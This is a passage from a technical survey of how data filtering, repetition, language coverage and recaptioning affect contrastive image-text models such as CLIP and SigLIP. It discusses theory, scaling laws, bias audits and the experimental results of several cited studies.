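Lucky matches add almost nothing when a quarter of the pairs are clean. When only 1% are clean, there are so many mismatched pairs that the lucky ones outnumber the clean ones, and both thresholds beat the perfect sorter. The theorem guarantees this advantage only below a clean fraction of about 1/256, but because it gives upper bounds, the advantage can begin at a higher fraction.

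### Tests on artificial and real data

Pareek and colleagues checked the formulas on 10 million artificial pairs with four hidden dimensions. The image vectors had ten numbers, the text vectors had eight, and γ was 10,000. They set the filtering threshold to zero without tuning it. As they lowered η from 1 to 0.001, the unfiltered error grew as 1/η, while the filtered error grew as 1/√η at first and then levelled off. Both results departed from the formulas at the lowest values of η, where 10 million pairs were too few for the theory to apply.

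The formulas predict the ratio between errors better than the errors themselves. In a smaller test with 10,000 pairs and η = 0.3, the formula for unfiltered data gives an error of 0.033, but the measured error was 0.0017, mainly because the vectors contained so little noise. Filtering cut the error by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted 1/√0.3, or 1.8.

Pareek and colleagues take their real-data evidence from Data Filtering Networks, where accuracy fell more slowly with filtering than without it as the data got noisier. This support is weak because Fang, Jose and colleagues changed only the data that trained their filters and always filtered the same pool, whereas η in the theory describes one dataset used for both. The theory also does not predict how suddenly their filters got worse when the training data included a few unfiltered pairs.

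The self-filtering experiments by Nicolicioiu and colleagues are a closer match to the theory, since a filter trained on the unfiltered pairs still raised average accuracy by about one point. But the theory predicts angles between directions, and no formula converts those angles into accuracy.

### How far the assumptions hold

The simplified loss for linear encoders gives every pair equal weight. In CLIP's actual loss, a mismatched pair can change the model much more than a clean pair it has already learned, as in the earlier bird example. Real mismatches may therefore do more harm than the formula predicts.

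The bounds require the number of pairs, *n*, to be at least of order *d*/η², where *d* is the length of the longer vector and η is the fraction of pairs that are clean. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, this means roughly 16,000 pairs if a quarter are clean and 10 million if 1% are, which large web datasets easily exceed. With 512 hidden dimensions, the length of the shared vectors in some CLIP models, the flat part of the bound would begin at about four clean pairs in a million and require some 70 trillion pairs. It could matter in practice only if far fewer dimensions carry the shared content.

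**The best threshold.** The theorem shows that a good threshold exists, but the best one depends on *n* and η, and a developer doesn't know η. The exact choice made little difference in the smaller test, where keeping anywhere from 20% to 50% of the pairs gave errors between 0.0009 and 0.0010. But keeping only 1% gave an error of 0.0029, which was worse than not filtering.

Other theories of data selection lead to different conclusions about what to keep. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives conditions under which a pruned dataset beats the full one, and tests them on ImageNet. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) finds that the best strategy for ordinary classification can be to discard almost everything except the hardest examples. A filter based on image-text similarity does nearly the opposite, because it removes the pairs whose images and captions match least. This makes sense when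 low-scoring pairs usually have wrong captions, but much less sense when the captions are right and the pairs are merely difficult.

If the teacher's directions are slightly wrong, its scores favour pairs that fit the error, and the student then learns from those pairs. In their proof, Pareek and colleagues remove this effect by strengthening the penalty in the teacher's training. But a stronger penalty only shrinks all the scores together. As they note, it doesn't change which pairs the filter keeps, so it can't reduce the teacher's influence on the student.

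The size of this influence depends on the noise. Selecting mismatched pairs by score stretches each direction in proportion to its variance, which is 1 + 1/γ along the true directions and 1/γ elsewhere. The student therefore inherits a fraction 1/(1 + γ) of the teacher's error from these pairs. This fraction is negligible at γ = 10,000, the value used in the experiment, but it is half at γ = 1, and the teacher's error grows as 1/η. The claim that filtered error stops depending on η therefore probably holds for nearly noise-free vectors but is doubtful for noisy ones.

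Pareek and colleagues measure the error in the image directions and text directions separately, without checking that the two correspond. In their model, images vary more along the image directions than along any others, so these directions can be found without any text. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, would find them with an error of order 1/√*n* even if all the captions were shuffled. Contrastive training on very noisy pairs without a filter does worse than that, so it is less surprising that filtering can bring the error back to 1/√*n*. Ignoring the text would work less well on real images, which also vary a lot in ways that have little to do with their subject, such as lighting.

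The measure is closer to a linear probe than to zero-shot classification, which needs the two encoders to correspond. Pareek and colleagues discuss other measures that test this correspondence, but their theorem doesn't cover those measures. The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy under distribution shift, so it gives no reason to expect filtering to raise or lower effective robustness.

### When the mismatches follow a pattern

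The most important assumption is that mismatches are random, so they cancel in the average product. Consistent faults, such as captions that never mention a photo's background, remain in that average.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, studied captions that omit or alter certain kinds of content. They proved that contrastive training on such captions keeps only the content the captions report faithfully, however large the dataset. In one test, they used templates to caption photographs of objects with known shapes, colours and sizes. When the captions never mentioned size, or gave the wrong size 90% of the time, the model's features contained no information about size.

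The proof assumes that the encoders have exactly as many outputs as there are properties that the captions describe faithfully, so none are left for other properties. A real CLIP model has no such limit, and Cai and colleagues accept that large datasets may average out occasional errors. They also tested models trained on LAION-400M, whose captions often name objects and animals but rarely mention emotions. The models were much worse at recognising emotions, which fits the theory, although emotions are probably harder to recognise anyway.

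Such omissions can help under distribution shift. If backgrounds change between training and use, a model trained on captions that never mention them is less likely to rely on them. In a simulation with ten properties, Cai and colleagues shifted two of them at test time. Leaving those two out of the text improved accuracy under shift, while describing more properties improved accuracy on unshifted data. The benefit depends on omitting the properties that shift, which random caption swaps don't do.

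Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment*, analysed patterned image-caption mismatches using nonlinear encoders with one hidden layer. Their example is a photo of a blue Mercedes with a caption that gives the price but doesn't describe the scene. In their model, a noisy caption may omit a feature of the image and may also contain a particular unrelated feature, so that cars repeatedly appear with prices.

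They show that a neuron exposed to such pairs learns both features together. Suppose a neuron's response to cars starts at 1 and its response to prices at 0. At each step, each response grows by 7% of itself plus 3% of the other, where the 3% comes from the false association. After 100 steps, the two are almost equal, at about 6,900 each. If each response instead grows by 9.9% of itself plus 0.1% of the other, the response to prices after 100 steps is only 9% of the response to cars.

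Sun and colleagues use "filtering" to mean choosing between captions without discarding any images. They first train on all the pairs, then tune a caption generator on a smaller set of clean pairs. For each noisy image, they keep the original or the generated caption, whichever fits better, and train again. Unlike Pareek and colleagues' method, this one needs clean data.

Their theorem covers zero-shot classification of images whose features differ slightly from those in training. A model trained on the original captions misclassifies a fixed share of these images, even with more pairs of the same kind. With the repaired captions, the failure rate approaches zero as the number of features grows. Classification error is closer to what users care about than angles between directions, but the shift is mild compared with going from photographs to sketches. The theorem also gives no formula for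 how the error depends on η, so it can't be used to check the rates for random mismatches.

Sun and colleagues tested this on a real CLIP model trained on Conceptual Captions by shuffling some of the captions and retraining only the last layer. Average zero-shot accuracy on six datasets was 42.9% with no shuffling, 37.1% with 10% of captions shuffled and 34.5% with 80%. The neurons also became more alike, as the theory predicts for mixed features. But most of the drop in accuracy came with the first 10% of shuffling, whereas an error proportional to 1/η would grow slowly at first and then faster. Random shuffling also creates no repeated false association like the one between cars and prices, so the experiment doesn't test the case the theorem describes.

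## How much data should be discarded, and what is lost with it?

In the theory of filtering, a model trains on each pair once, but developers usually decide in advance how many examples a model will train on. The more pairs they discard, the more often they repeat the rest. A model learns less from repeated pairs than from new ones, so the best cut-off depends on how long the model trains. It also depends on what the model is for, because filters remove some subjects, languages and groups of people more often than others.

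### How repetition reduces the value of good pairs

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, began with a standard formula for a model's error *y* after training on *n* examples:

$$y = a\,n^{b} + d$$

The constant *d* is the error that no amount of training removes, and *a* sets the scale. The exponent *b* is negative, and the more negative it is, the faster the error falls. To measure *b*, they ranked DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs by T-MARS score, split the top 40% into four equal bands and trained models on each band separately. On ImageNet, *b* was −0.18 for the top band and −0.10 for the fourth.

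They then assumed that the exponent shrinks each time the model sees the same pair again. After *k* earlier showings, it is

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

where τ is the half-life, the number of repetitions that cuts the exponent in half. The error after *k* passes through the same *N* pairs is then

$$y_k = d + a \cdot N^{b_1} \cdot 2^{b_2} \cdot \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{b_3} \cdots \left(\tfrac{k}{k-1}\right)^{b_k}$$

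Each factor after the first pass stands for one more pass, with its own weaker exponent.

Suppose the half-life of the top band is four repetitions, which fits the finding that its value drops below the fourth band's after the fourth pass. A developer who has been training on the top band can either repeat it or use the same number of new pairs from the fourth band. The next table shows the share of the removable error (the part above *d*) that each choice would eliminate.

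| Next pass | Exponent for the repeated top band | Error removed by repeating it (%) | Error removed by new pairs from the fourth band (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | −0.151 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 4th | −0.107 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 5th | −0.090 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10th | −0.038 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

At first, repeating the best image-text pairs is clearly better than adding new pairs of lower quality, but by the tenth pass, the new pairs are more than twice as useful.

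When a developer combines several bands, the mixture's exponent is the average of the bands' exponents, and its half-life grows in proportion to the number of bands. This is because contrastive training compares each image with the captions of other pairs, so four times as many pairs give sixteen times as many combinations. Goyal and colleagues used these rules to predict how well models would perform before training them on the mixtures, and the results came close to the predictions.

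### When looser filtering wins

They also compared LAION's filter, which kept about 10% of the pool, with no filtering. After 128 million training examples, average accuracy on 18 tasks was 7.5 points higher with the filtered data. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered data did better. By then, each filtered pair had been used about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

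This doesn't mean that long training runs need no filter, since keeping 10% is only one option. For ImageNet, the formula gave these cut-offs as the best:

| Training examples | Equivalent passes through the whole pool | Best share to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | Up to 0.8 | Top 10% |
| 100 to 350 million | 0.8 to 2.7 | Top 20% |
| 350 to 640 million | 2.7 to 5 | Top 30% |

This fits the longer training runs by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in which the top 30% did worse than the full dataset.

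Evidence from larger models is less direct. Goyal and colleagues applied their formula to published CLIP models trained on 3 to 34 billion examples, and it accurately predicted their errors. Those models differed in architecture, dataset size and length of training, but not in how strictly their data was filtered, so the result supports the account of repetition more than the advice on how much data to discard. Goyal and colleagues also used only one batch size and don't know whether the exponents stay the same in a pool 100 times as large.

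If the ratios in the table carried over, strict filters would still suit many large projects. Even a run of 34 billion examples is less than one pass through LAION-5B's roughly 50 billion candidates, so keeping a tenth of them would be close to the best choice for ImageNet accuracy.

### One hundred billion unfiltered pairs

ImageNet accuracy may be the wrong measure of what extra data adds. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. They removed harmful images, personal information and copies of test images, but did not filter by quality or language. They then drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs.

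They trained SigLIP models of three sizes (B, L and H, from smallest to largest) on each dataset. SigLIP resembles CLIP but judges each image-text combination separately as a match or a mismatch. Every model trained on 100 billion examples, which meant 100 passes through the smallest dataset, ten through the middle one and one through the largest.

Besides the usual benchmarks, the evaluation also used photographs from many countries. Dollar Street shows household items in homes at different income levels, GeoDE shows everyday objects from six world regions, and a set of landmark photos covers 84 countries. In some tests, the model has to name the object. In geolocation tests, a linear probe trained on ten images per place predicts where other images came from. The table gives error rates for the largest model.

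| Test | 1 billion pairs (%) | 10 billion pairs (%) | 100 billion pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| COCO, finding the image | 64.9 | 60.3 | 59.3 |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Landmarks, naming the landmark | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Dollar Street, geolocation | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |

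Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs barely changed the results on the usual benchmarks. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences mostly go in one direction, gave a p-value of 0.9, meaning that differences at least this lopsided would occur about 90% of the time if the extra data had no effect. For the tests of cultural diversity, the p-value was 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation for those gains.

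But most of the cultural gain is in geolocation. Averaged over the three model sizes, the larger dataset lowered the error on Dollar Street geolocation by 5.0 points, but the error in naming Dollar Street objects by only 0.2. The gain was 1.2 points on landmarks and 0.7 on ImageNet. With the extra data, the models clearly learned more about how places differ, but there is much less evidence that they got better at recognising ordinary objects in those places.

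The gains from the larger dataset also didn't carry over consistently when Wang and colleagues built the image encoders into PaliGemma, a vision-language model.

### Rare languages and gender bias

To test performance across languages, Wang and colleagues used Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 photos with human-written captions in 36 languages. Seven of these languages, including Bengali, Hebrew and Swahili, together make up 0.8% of the training data. Training the largest model on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion lowered its average retrieval error by 2.8 points in the seven rare languages and by 1.3 points in the others.

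Telugu, which makes up 0.036% of the data, gained 4.9 points on finding the right image for a caption. But Maori, which makes up 0.001%, or roughly a million pairs even in the full dataset, stayed at about 99% error.

Raising each rare language to 1% of the training examples markedly improved retrieval in those languages, while ImageNet error for the medium-sized model rose only from 28.5% to 28.8%. For Maori, reaching 1% means showing the model each pair about a thousand times. If repeated pairs lose value as quickly as Goyal and colleagues found, the model would learn very little from most of those repetitions.

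Training on more data did not reduce gender bias. Models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion pairs both labeled about 85% of random ImageNet images "male" when the only options were "male" and "female". Associations between gender and jobs, such as "secretary" versus "manager", did not weaken either, so more data from the same source evidently reproduces them.

Wang and colleagues report that differences in accuracy between groups shrank. This holds for GeoDE's regions, where the gap between the best and worst fell for all three model sizes. The evidence on income is weak. On Dollar Street, the gap between the richest and poorest homes fell from 33.0 to 32.1 points for the largest model and grew slightly for the medium-sized one.

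### What a quality filter costs at equal size

Wang and colleagues tested filtering directly with three sets of 5 billion pairs. The first was a random sample of the English pairs, and the second contained English pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP. They selected the third with a classifier they had trained on web data to separate matching from mismatched pairs. The table gives the error rates of medium-sized models after 30 billion training examples.

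| Test | Random English pairs (%) | CLIP filter (%) | Classifier filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 37.0 | 34.0 | 36.2 |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 49.4 | 51.4 | 47.1 |
| Landmarks, naming the landmark | 44.2 | 46.4 | 70.2 |
| Dollar Street, geolocation | 72.5 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 68.9 | 78.2 | 86.8 |

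A model trained on the CLIP-filtered data scored 0.4 points higher on ImageNet than one trained on the random sample, but about ten points lower on Dollar Street geolocation. Both datasets were English and the same size, so neither language nor size can explain the loss. The filter must have removed images or captions that help a model distinguish places.

The classifier filter gave the worst results on geolocation but the best on Dollar Street objects. A model can therefore get better at naming objects from many countries while getting worse at guessing the country. This is another reason not to treat geolocation as a measure of robustness.

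The CLIP filter also did more harm for the richest homes than for the poorest. Compared with the random sample, it raised the error in naming Dollar Street objects by 3.4 points in the richest homes and 0.8 points in the poorest. It reduced one form of gender bias, lowering the share of random images for which the model chose "male" from 81% to about 64%.

These experiments also show that repetition can't be the only reason filtering matters less in longer runs. The CLIP filter's lead on ImageNet fell from 3.5 points after 1 billion examples to 1.4 after 5 billion, when the models had seen each pair only once. The lead then stayed between 1.5 and 1.8 points until 20 billion examples, and fell to 0.4 at 30 billion.

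### Whose images CLIP filtering removes

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) scored the image-text pairs in DataComp's smallest pool with OpenAI's CLIP to see what such a filter discards. They kept the highest-scoring 30% and compared the share of each group that passed.

Pass rates varied widely by language. English captions passed 48% of the time, and among other languages, Western European ones such as Spanish and Dutch passed most often. English made up 35.5% of the pool, so its share after filtering must have been about 57%. The scoring model learned mostly from English, so this is unsurprising, but it means that the filter rejects many accurate captions.

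Websites with non-Western country domains also had lower pass rates. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, some of these differences remained but were smaller. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than captions with other identity words.

Hong and colleagues used face-recognition software to estimate the gender and age of people in the images. The software labelled 42% more images male than female before filtering, and 64% more after it. Older women passed the filter less often than men of the same age, while girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that were already less common lost a larger share of their images.

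The pattern has exceptions. In a separate analysis by race, images grouped as Asian had the lowest pass rate. But images grouped as white passed less often than those grouped as Black or Latino, even though white people appeared in two-thirds of the images.

All these group labels are estimates, and face software makes more errors on some people than on others. The comparison also doesn't show why a group's images passed the filter less often. They may come from websites with worse alt-text, and then the filter would be removing bad captions as intended. Hong and colleagues didn't train models on the filtered data, so the audit measures changes in the dataset rather than harm to users.

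### What English-only training leaves out

Many developers also filter by language, deliberately or through CLIP scores. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by training small SigLIP models on English pairs, on pairs in all languages, and on the same worldwide pairs with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion examples and repeated each setting three times. The translated set separates the benefit of worldwide images from the benefit of being able to read other languages.

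| Test | English pairs only (%) | Worldwide pairs (%) | Worldwide pairs, translated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, right caption first | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Dollar Street objects, accuracy | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks, accuracy | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE country, 25 images per place | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

Models trained on English-only data did better on ImageNet and COCO but worse on the tests with images from around the world. One of them labeled the Milad Tower in Iran as Toronto's CN Tower. Translation added 3.3 points on landmarks, probably because the landmark names in the test are in English.

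Here the loss did fall more heavily on poorer households. On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of items in homes with a monthly income below $200 and 62.4% in the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 points. The model trained on translated worldwide data had a gap of 27.4 points.

Pouget and colleagues repeated the comparison after discarding about 60% of the pairs with a quality filter trained on worldwide data. The worldwide set was still better on Dollar Street, GeoDE and landmarks, and worse on ImageNet. Removing poorly matched pairs therefore doesn't make up for discarding other languages.

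### Why higher average accuracy can mean less robustness

A CLIP score depends on whether the caption fits the image and on whether the scoring model's training data covered the subject and the language. Suppose a photo shows an open cooking fire and its caption correctly calls it a stove. A model trained mainly on images of modern kitchens may give the pair a low score. Discarding many such pairs can raise the clean fraction η but reduce variety, leaving a model trained on the remaining data with even fewer examples of those stoves to learn from.

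A standard test can hide the loss. Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 80% to 82% on images from well-represented countries and lowers it from 60% to 50% on images from elsewhere. If 95% of the test images come from the first group, average accuracy rises from 79.0% to 80.4%. If users' images come equally from both groups, the average falls from 70% to 66%. Effective robustness falls by more than 4 points, because a model with higher standard accuracy is expected to do better under shift too.

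The usual robustness tests don't reveal this either. ImageNet's photographs come mostly from a few Western countries, and its shifted versions change image style or difficulty without systematically varying country or income. In DataComp's experiments, the CLIP filter improved accuracy on six shifted test sets. This is compatible with the losses Wang and colleagues found on Dollar Street and landmarks, because the two groups tested different shifts.

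### Keeping coverage while filtering

Filters unrelated to caption quality can have similar side effects. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes removing violent and sexual images from an image generator's training data. The filters cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the filtered data produced almost exclusively pictures of men, more so than one trained on the unfiltered data. OpenAI suspects that the original images showed women more often than men in sexualised contexts, and that its classifiers may also have been biased.

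OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had made rarer. Its example starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs and a filter that removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Cats then outnumber dogs two to one, so each dog photo should count twice. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set the weight to

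$$w(\text{image}) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{filtered}\mid\text{image})}$$

Reweighting gives a weight of 4 to an image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set. It reduced the changes for "woman" and "man" to about 1% each. But it can't restore a subject that the filter removed completely, and putting a large weight on a few images has much the same drawback as repeating them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company instead loosened the filters for the next version of the generator, which enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women.

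Developers can also change the order or proportions of the training data. Pouget and colleagues trained a model mostly on translated worldwide pairs and finished with English ones. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet, at 70.3%, and was 2.1 points better on landmarks. Mixing equal parts of both sets throughout training lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points and raised landmark accuracy by 4.5. Training on English pairs first and worldwide pairs last gave good landmark accuracy but lowered ImageNet accuracy more.

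*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is designed to preserve coverage during selection. The original MetaCLIP balances the data by capping the number of captions for each common concept, but it was built for English. An English list of concepts would miss most Telugu captions, and a cap suited to English would rarely affect a language with little text. Chuang, Li and colleagues extended curation to image-text pairs from around the world and trained CLIP models on them from scratch. They also wanted to overcome the "curse of multilinguality", the tendency of multilingual models to do worse in English than English-only ones.

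Chuang and colleagues don't use an existing model to score the pairs, so their dataset can't inherit such a model's gaps in knowledge. But they select pairs by text alone, as the original MetaCLIP did, so mismatched captions still get through.

MetaCLIP 2 used no separate translation system or special architecture. It scored 57.4% on CVQA, which asks questions about images from many cultures, and 50.2% on Babel-ImageNet, which translates ImageNet's class names into many languages. It also scored 64.3% on finding captions in Crossmodal-3600.

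Only the first of these is much of a test of cultural coverage. Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference on Crossmodal-3600 between models trained on English-only data and models trained on worldwide data when the captions were in English. But many of the benchmark's photos from non-Western countries look like tourists' pictures, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars.

Models trained on worldwide data can still perform well in English. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that its smallest multilingual model scored 74.0% on ImageNet and 66.1% on ObjectNet, while an English-trained OpenCLIP model of the same size scored 72.8% and 59.6%. But SigLIP 2 also uses a different training method, so the data may not explain its higher scores.

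Rare languages are still a weakness of both model families. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) describes a fix that retrains only the first three or four blocks of the text encoder and leaves the image encoder unchanged. This could help a model read Telugu captions, but it can't teach the image encoder about objects missing from its training images.

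## Can bad captions be repaired or their effect reduced instead?

Filters discard a pair when its text is bad, even if the image is good. A developer could instead write a better caption, change the training loss so that bad pairs count less, or correct the model after training.

### BLIP's loop of writing and filtering

Li and colleagues had BLIP clean up its own training data in five steps:

1. Train a model on 14 million images. Most have web text, and the rest come from the hand-annotated COCO and Visual Genome.
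2. Make two copies and tune both on COCO, one to write captions and the other to detect whether a text matches an image.
3. Use the captioner to write one caption for every web image.
4. Use the filter to remove mismatched texts, including the captioner's own.
5. Train a new model on the remaining pairs and the human-captioned images.

The captioner wrote "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset" for the photograph whose web caption was "from bridge near my house".

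In a test of finding the right Flickr photo for a caption, the loop of captioning and filtering raised accuracy from 82.1% to 84.9%. Either step alone gave less than 84%. With 129 million training images, the loop raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.0%, or to 85.5% with a larger captioner and filter.

The final model scored higher when the captioner wrote more varied captions. When the captioner always looked for the most probable caption, the filter rejected 19% of texts and the final model scored 83.1%. When it drew words at random from the likely options, the filter rejected 25%, but the model scored 84.9%. The captioner and filter also worked better as separate models. When they shared weights, the filter rejected only 8% of texts and accuracy fell to 83.7%, probably because the filter missed errors that the captioner made.

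The loop depends on clean human captions. *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) describes a version without them, in which a captioner trained on filtered web pairs wrote the new text and an existing CLIP model filtered it. This was only marginally better than filtering alone. Li and colleagues compared data with and without the loop only on retrieval and captioning, so their results don't show how the loop affects classification under distribution shift.

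### Mixing web and generated captions

In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) tested generated captions on DataComp's pools. Their best mixture at the medium scale kept the web text for the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. For the other images, they generated captions with BLIP2, BLIP's successor, and kept the captions that met the same threshold. Each cell below gives accuracy on ImageNet, followed by the average over DataComp's 38 tasks.

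| Pool | Web captions, top 30% | Generated captions for all images | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 5.1% / 17.3% | 7.6% / 20.0% | 7.6% / 19.7% |
| 128 million | 27.3% / 32.8% | 28.1% / 35.7% | 31.7% / 36.8% |
| 1.28 billion | 57.8% / 52.9% | 48.7% / 50.5% | 59.8% / 55.1% |

The mixture beat filtered web text at every scale. Generated captions alone did well on the smaller pools, but on the largest pool they were nine points behind on ImageNet. Keeping only the best half of them reduced this gap to about five points.

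Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that generated text gains new nouns and phrases more slowly than web text as the dataset grows. The second is that choosing the right images matters more in a large pool. When they kept only images similar to ImageNet's, web captions reached 63.1% and a mixture of web and generated captions reached 64.3%, so the generated captions added 1.2 points.

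### Why the best captioner may write worse training text

Developers usually rate captioning models by CIDEr, a score for how closely their captions resemble human ones. Tuning a captioning model on COCO raises this score. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on captions that two captioning models, BLIP2 and CoCa, generated before and after such tuning. They measured the captions' variety by counting the different three-word sequences in a million captions.

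| Captioner | CIDEr | Different three-word sequences | ImageNet (%) | Flickr retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 80.6 | 2.72 million | 28.1 | 50.7 |
| BLIP2, tuned on COCO | 119.7 | 1.97 million | 22.7 | 54.9 |
| CoCa | Very low | 4.45 million | 32.1 | 39.5 |
| CoCa, tuned on COCO | 106.5 | 1.81 million | 25.2 | 54.2 |

Tuning a captioning model made its captions less varied and lowered ImageNet accuracy by five to seven points, but it improved retrieval, where the test captions are plain descriptions much like COCO's. Generating BLIP2's captions with less randomness than usual also lowered ImageNet accuracy, from 28.1% to 21.2%.

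### What generated captions lose

Generated captions often leave out names. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* introduces Recap-DataComp-1B, a recaptioned version of DataComp-1B. One image had the web caption "Western Kingbird", and its new caption describes a small gray and yellow bird on a brown branch. The new caption includes more visual detail, but a model can't learn from it what a Western Kingbird looks like. BLIP similarly described a castle as "a large building with a lot of windows on it".

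Captioners that do produce names may invent them, and the resulting captions look like informative web text but are wrong. For a house whose web caption gave a street address, BLIP2 wrote a different address in Palm Beach.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the trade-off by keeping the 30% of images whose web text matched them best and replacing only the captions. ImageNet accuracy fell from 27.3% to 26.1%, while the average over 38 tasks rose from 32.8% to 34.6%. ImageNet accuracy fell much more when LAION's video project replaced DataComp's web text with short generated captions.

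The most useful comparison for distribution shift is between two models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. The model trained on the best 30% of web pairs reached 27.3%, and the model trained on the best 30% of pairs with generated captions reached 27.5%. The second did slightly better on the shifted versions of ImageNet, which suggests a small gain in effective robustness. But the two training sets contained different images, so the captions may not be the only cause.

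### Recaptioning in a 2026 model

*TuringViT* reports a much larger gain under distribution shift. Xpeng scored its candidate captions for fit, but also checked them against one another and favoured informative ones. It tested the effect on 25 million image-text pairs.

| Test set | Web captions (%) | New captions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 56.6 | 64.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 49.2 | 57.5 |
| ObjectNet | 36.6 | 53.7 |
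| ImageNet-A | 45.6 | 57.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 41.8 | 52.6 |

On the logit scale used for effective robustness, accuracy rose by 0.34 on ImageNet, 0.33 on ImageNetV2 and between 0.44 and 0.70 on the other four shifted test sets. If the lines for these test sets have slopes near one, the new captions improved effective robustness on those four sets but not on ImageNetV2.

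It is less clear that removing mismatches caused this. The new captions came from models trained on other data, so they brought in outside knowledge. Xpeng's training recipe also starts by teaching the image encoder to reproduce the features of an existing CLIP model. Training on images of varying resolution raised the six-set average by another 12.8 points, more than the 11.3 points from the new captions.

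The larger finished model, trained on 850 million pairs, beats SigLIP2 by 0.8 points on ImageNet and 5.4 on ImageNet-A, but trails it by 3.3 on ObjectNet, 1.9 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.4 on ImageNet-R. Xpeng suggests that its smaller dataset has too few images of unusual viewpoints, drawings and sketches, which better captions can't supply.

### Does filtering beat rewriting?

Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Filter & Align*, claim that filtering works better than BLIP's loop. They collected 8 to 10 captions for each of 1,000 COCO images and had people rank them by accuracy, completeness, vividness and context. They then trained a scoring model *f* on pairs of captions for the same image *I*, with the loss

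$$-\ln \sigma\big(f(I,\text{better caption}) - f(I,\text{worse caption})\big)$$

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.13 if the better caption scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The trained model then scores image-text pairs from the web, and the filter keeps the highest-scoring ones.

A BLIP model trained on 17.6 million filtered pairs reached a CIDEr of 104.4 on COCO, compared with 95.2 for one trained on 129 million pairs from BLIP's loop. On NoCaps, which tests captions for objects that COCO doesn't cover, the model trained on filtered pairs led by only 0.4 points on one part and 1.1 on the other. Zhang and colleagues trained their filter on COCO images, which may explain why it helped much more on COCO.

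The comparison of the two methods covered only captioning, so the claim doesn't extend to classification or robustness. The filter also builds on BLIP, whose training data included generated captions. In a separate test of filtering alone, a CLIP model trained on the best half of Conceptual Captions scored 15.0% on ImageNet, 13.0% on ImageNetV2 and 4.1% on ImageNet-A. With all 2.8 million pairs, the scores were 16.0%, 13.2% and 3.6%.

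Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest using both filtering and caption replacement. With their largest pool, filtered web text did better on ImageNet than replacing every caption, but a mixture of the two did better still. After rewriting its captions, Xpeng gained another 2.4 points on its six-set average by filtering its pairs down to 20 million.

### Soft targets from a slower copy of the model

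Developers can also leave the captions alone and change what the model learns from them. *Align before Fuse* (2021) introduces ALBEF, which trains alongside a slowly updated copy of itself. After each step, the copy's parameters θ′ move a little towards the model's current parameters θ:

$$\theta' \leftarrow m\,\theta' + (1-m)\,\theta$$

with *m* just below 1. The copy computes its own softmax shares, *q*, for the captions in the batch. The model's shares, *p*, then have to fit both the recorded caption and the copy's shares:

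$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \alpha\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

KL measures how far one set of shares is from another, and α sets how much the copy counts.

If α is 0.4 and the copy and the model agree, every correction shrinks by 40%, whether the recorded pairing is right or wrong. In the earlier example of a bird photo recorded with a caption about a potted plant, the slope on the plant caption goes from −19.6 to −11.8.

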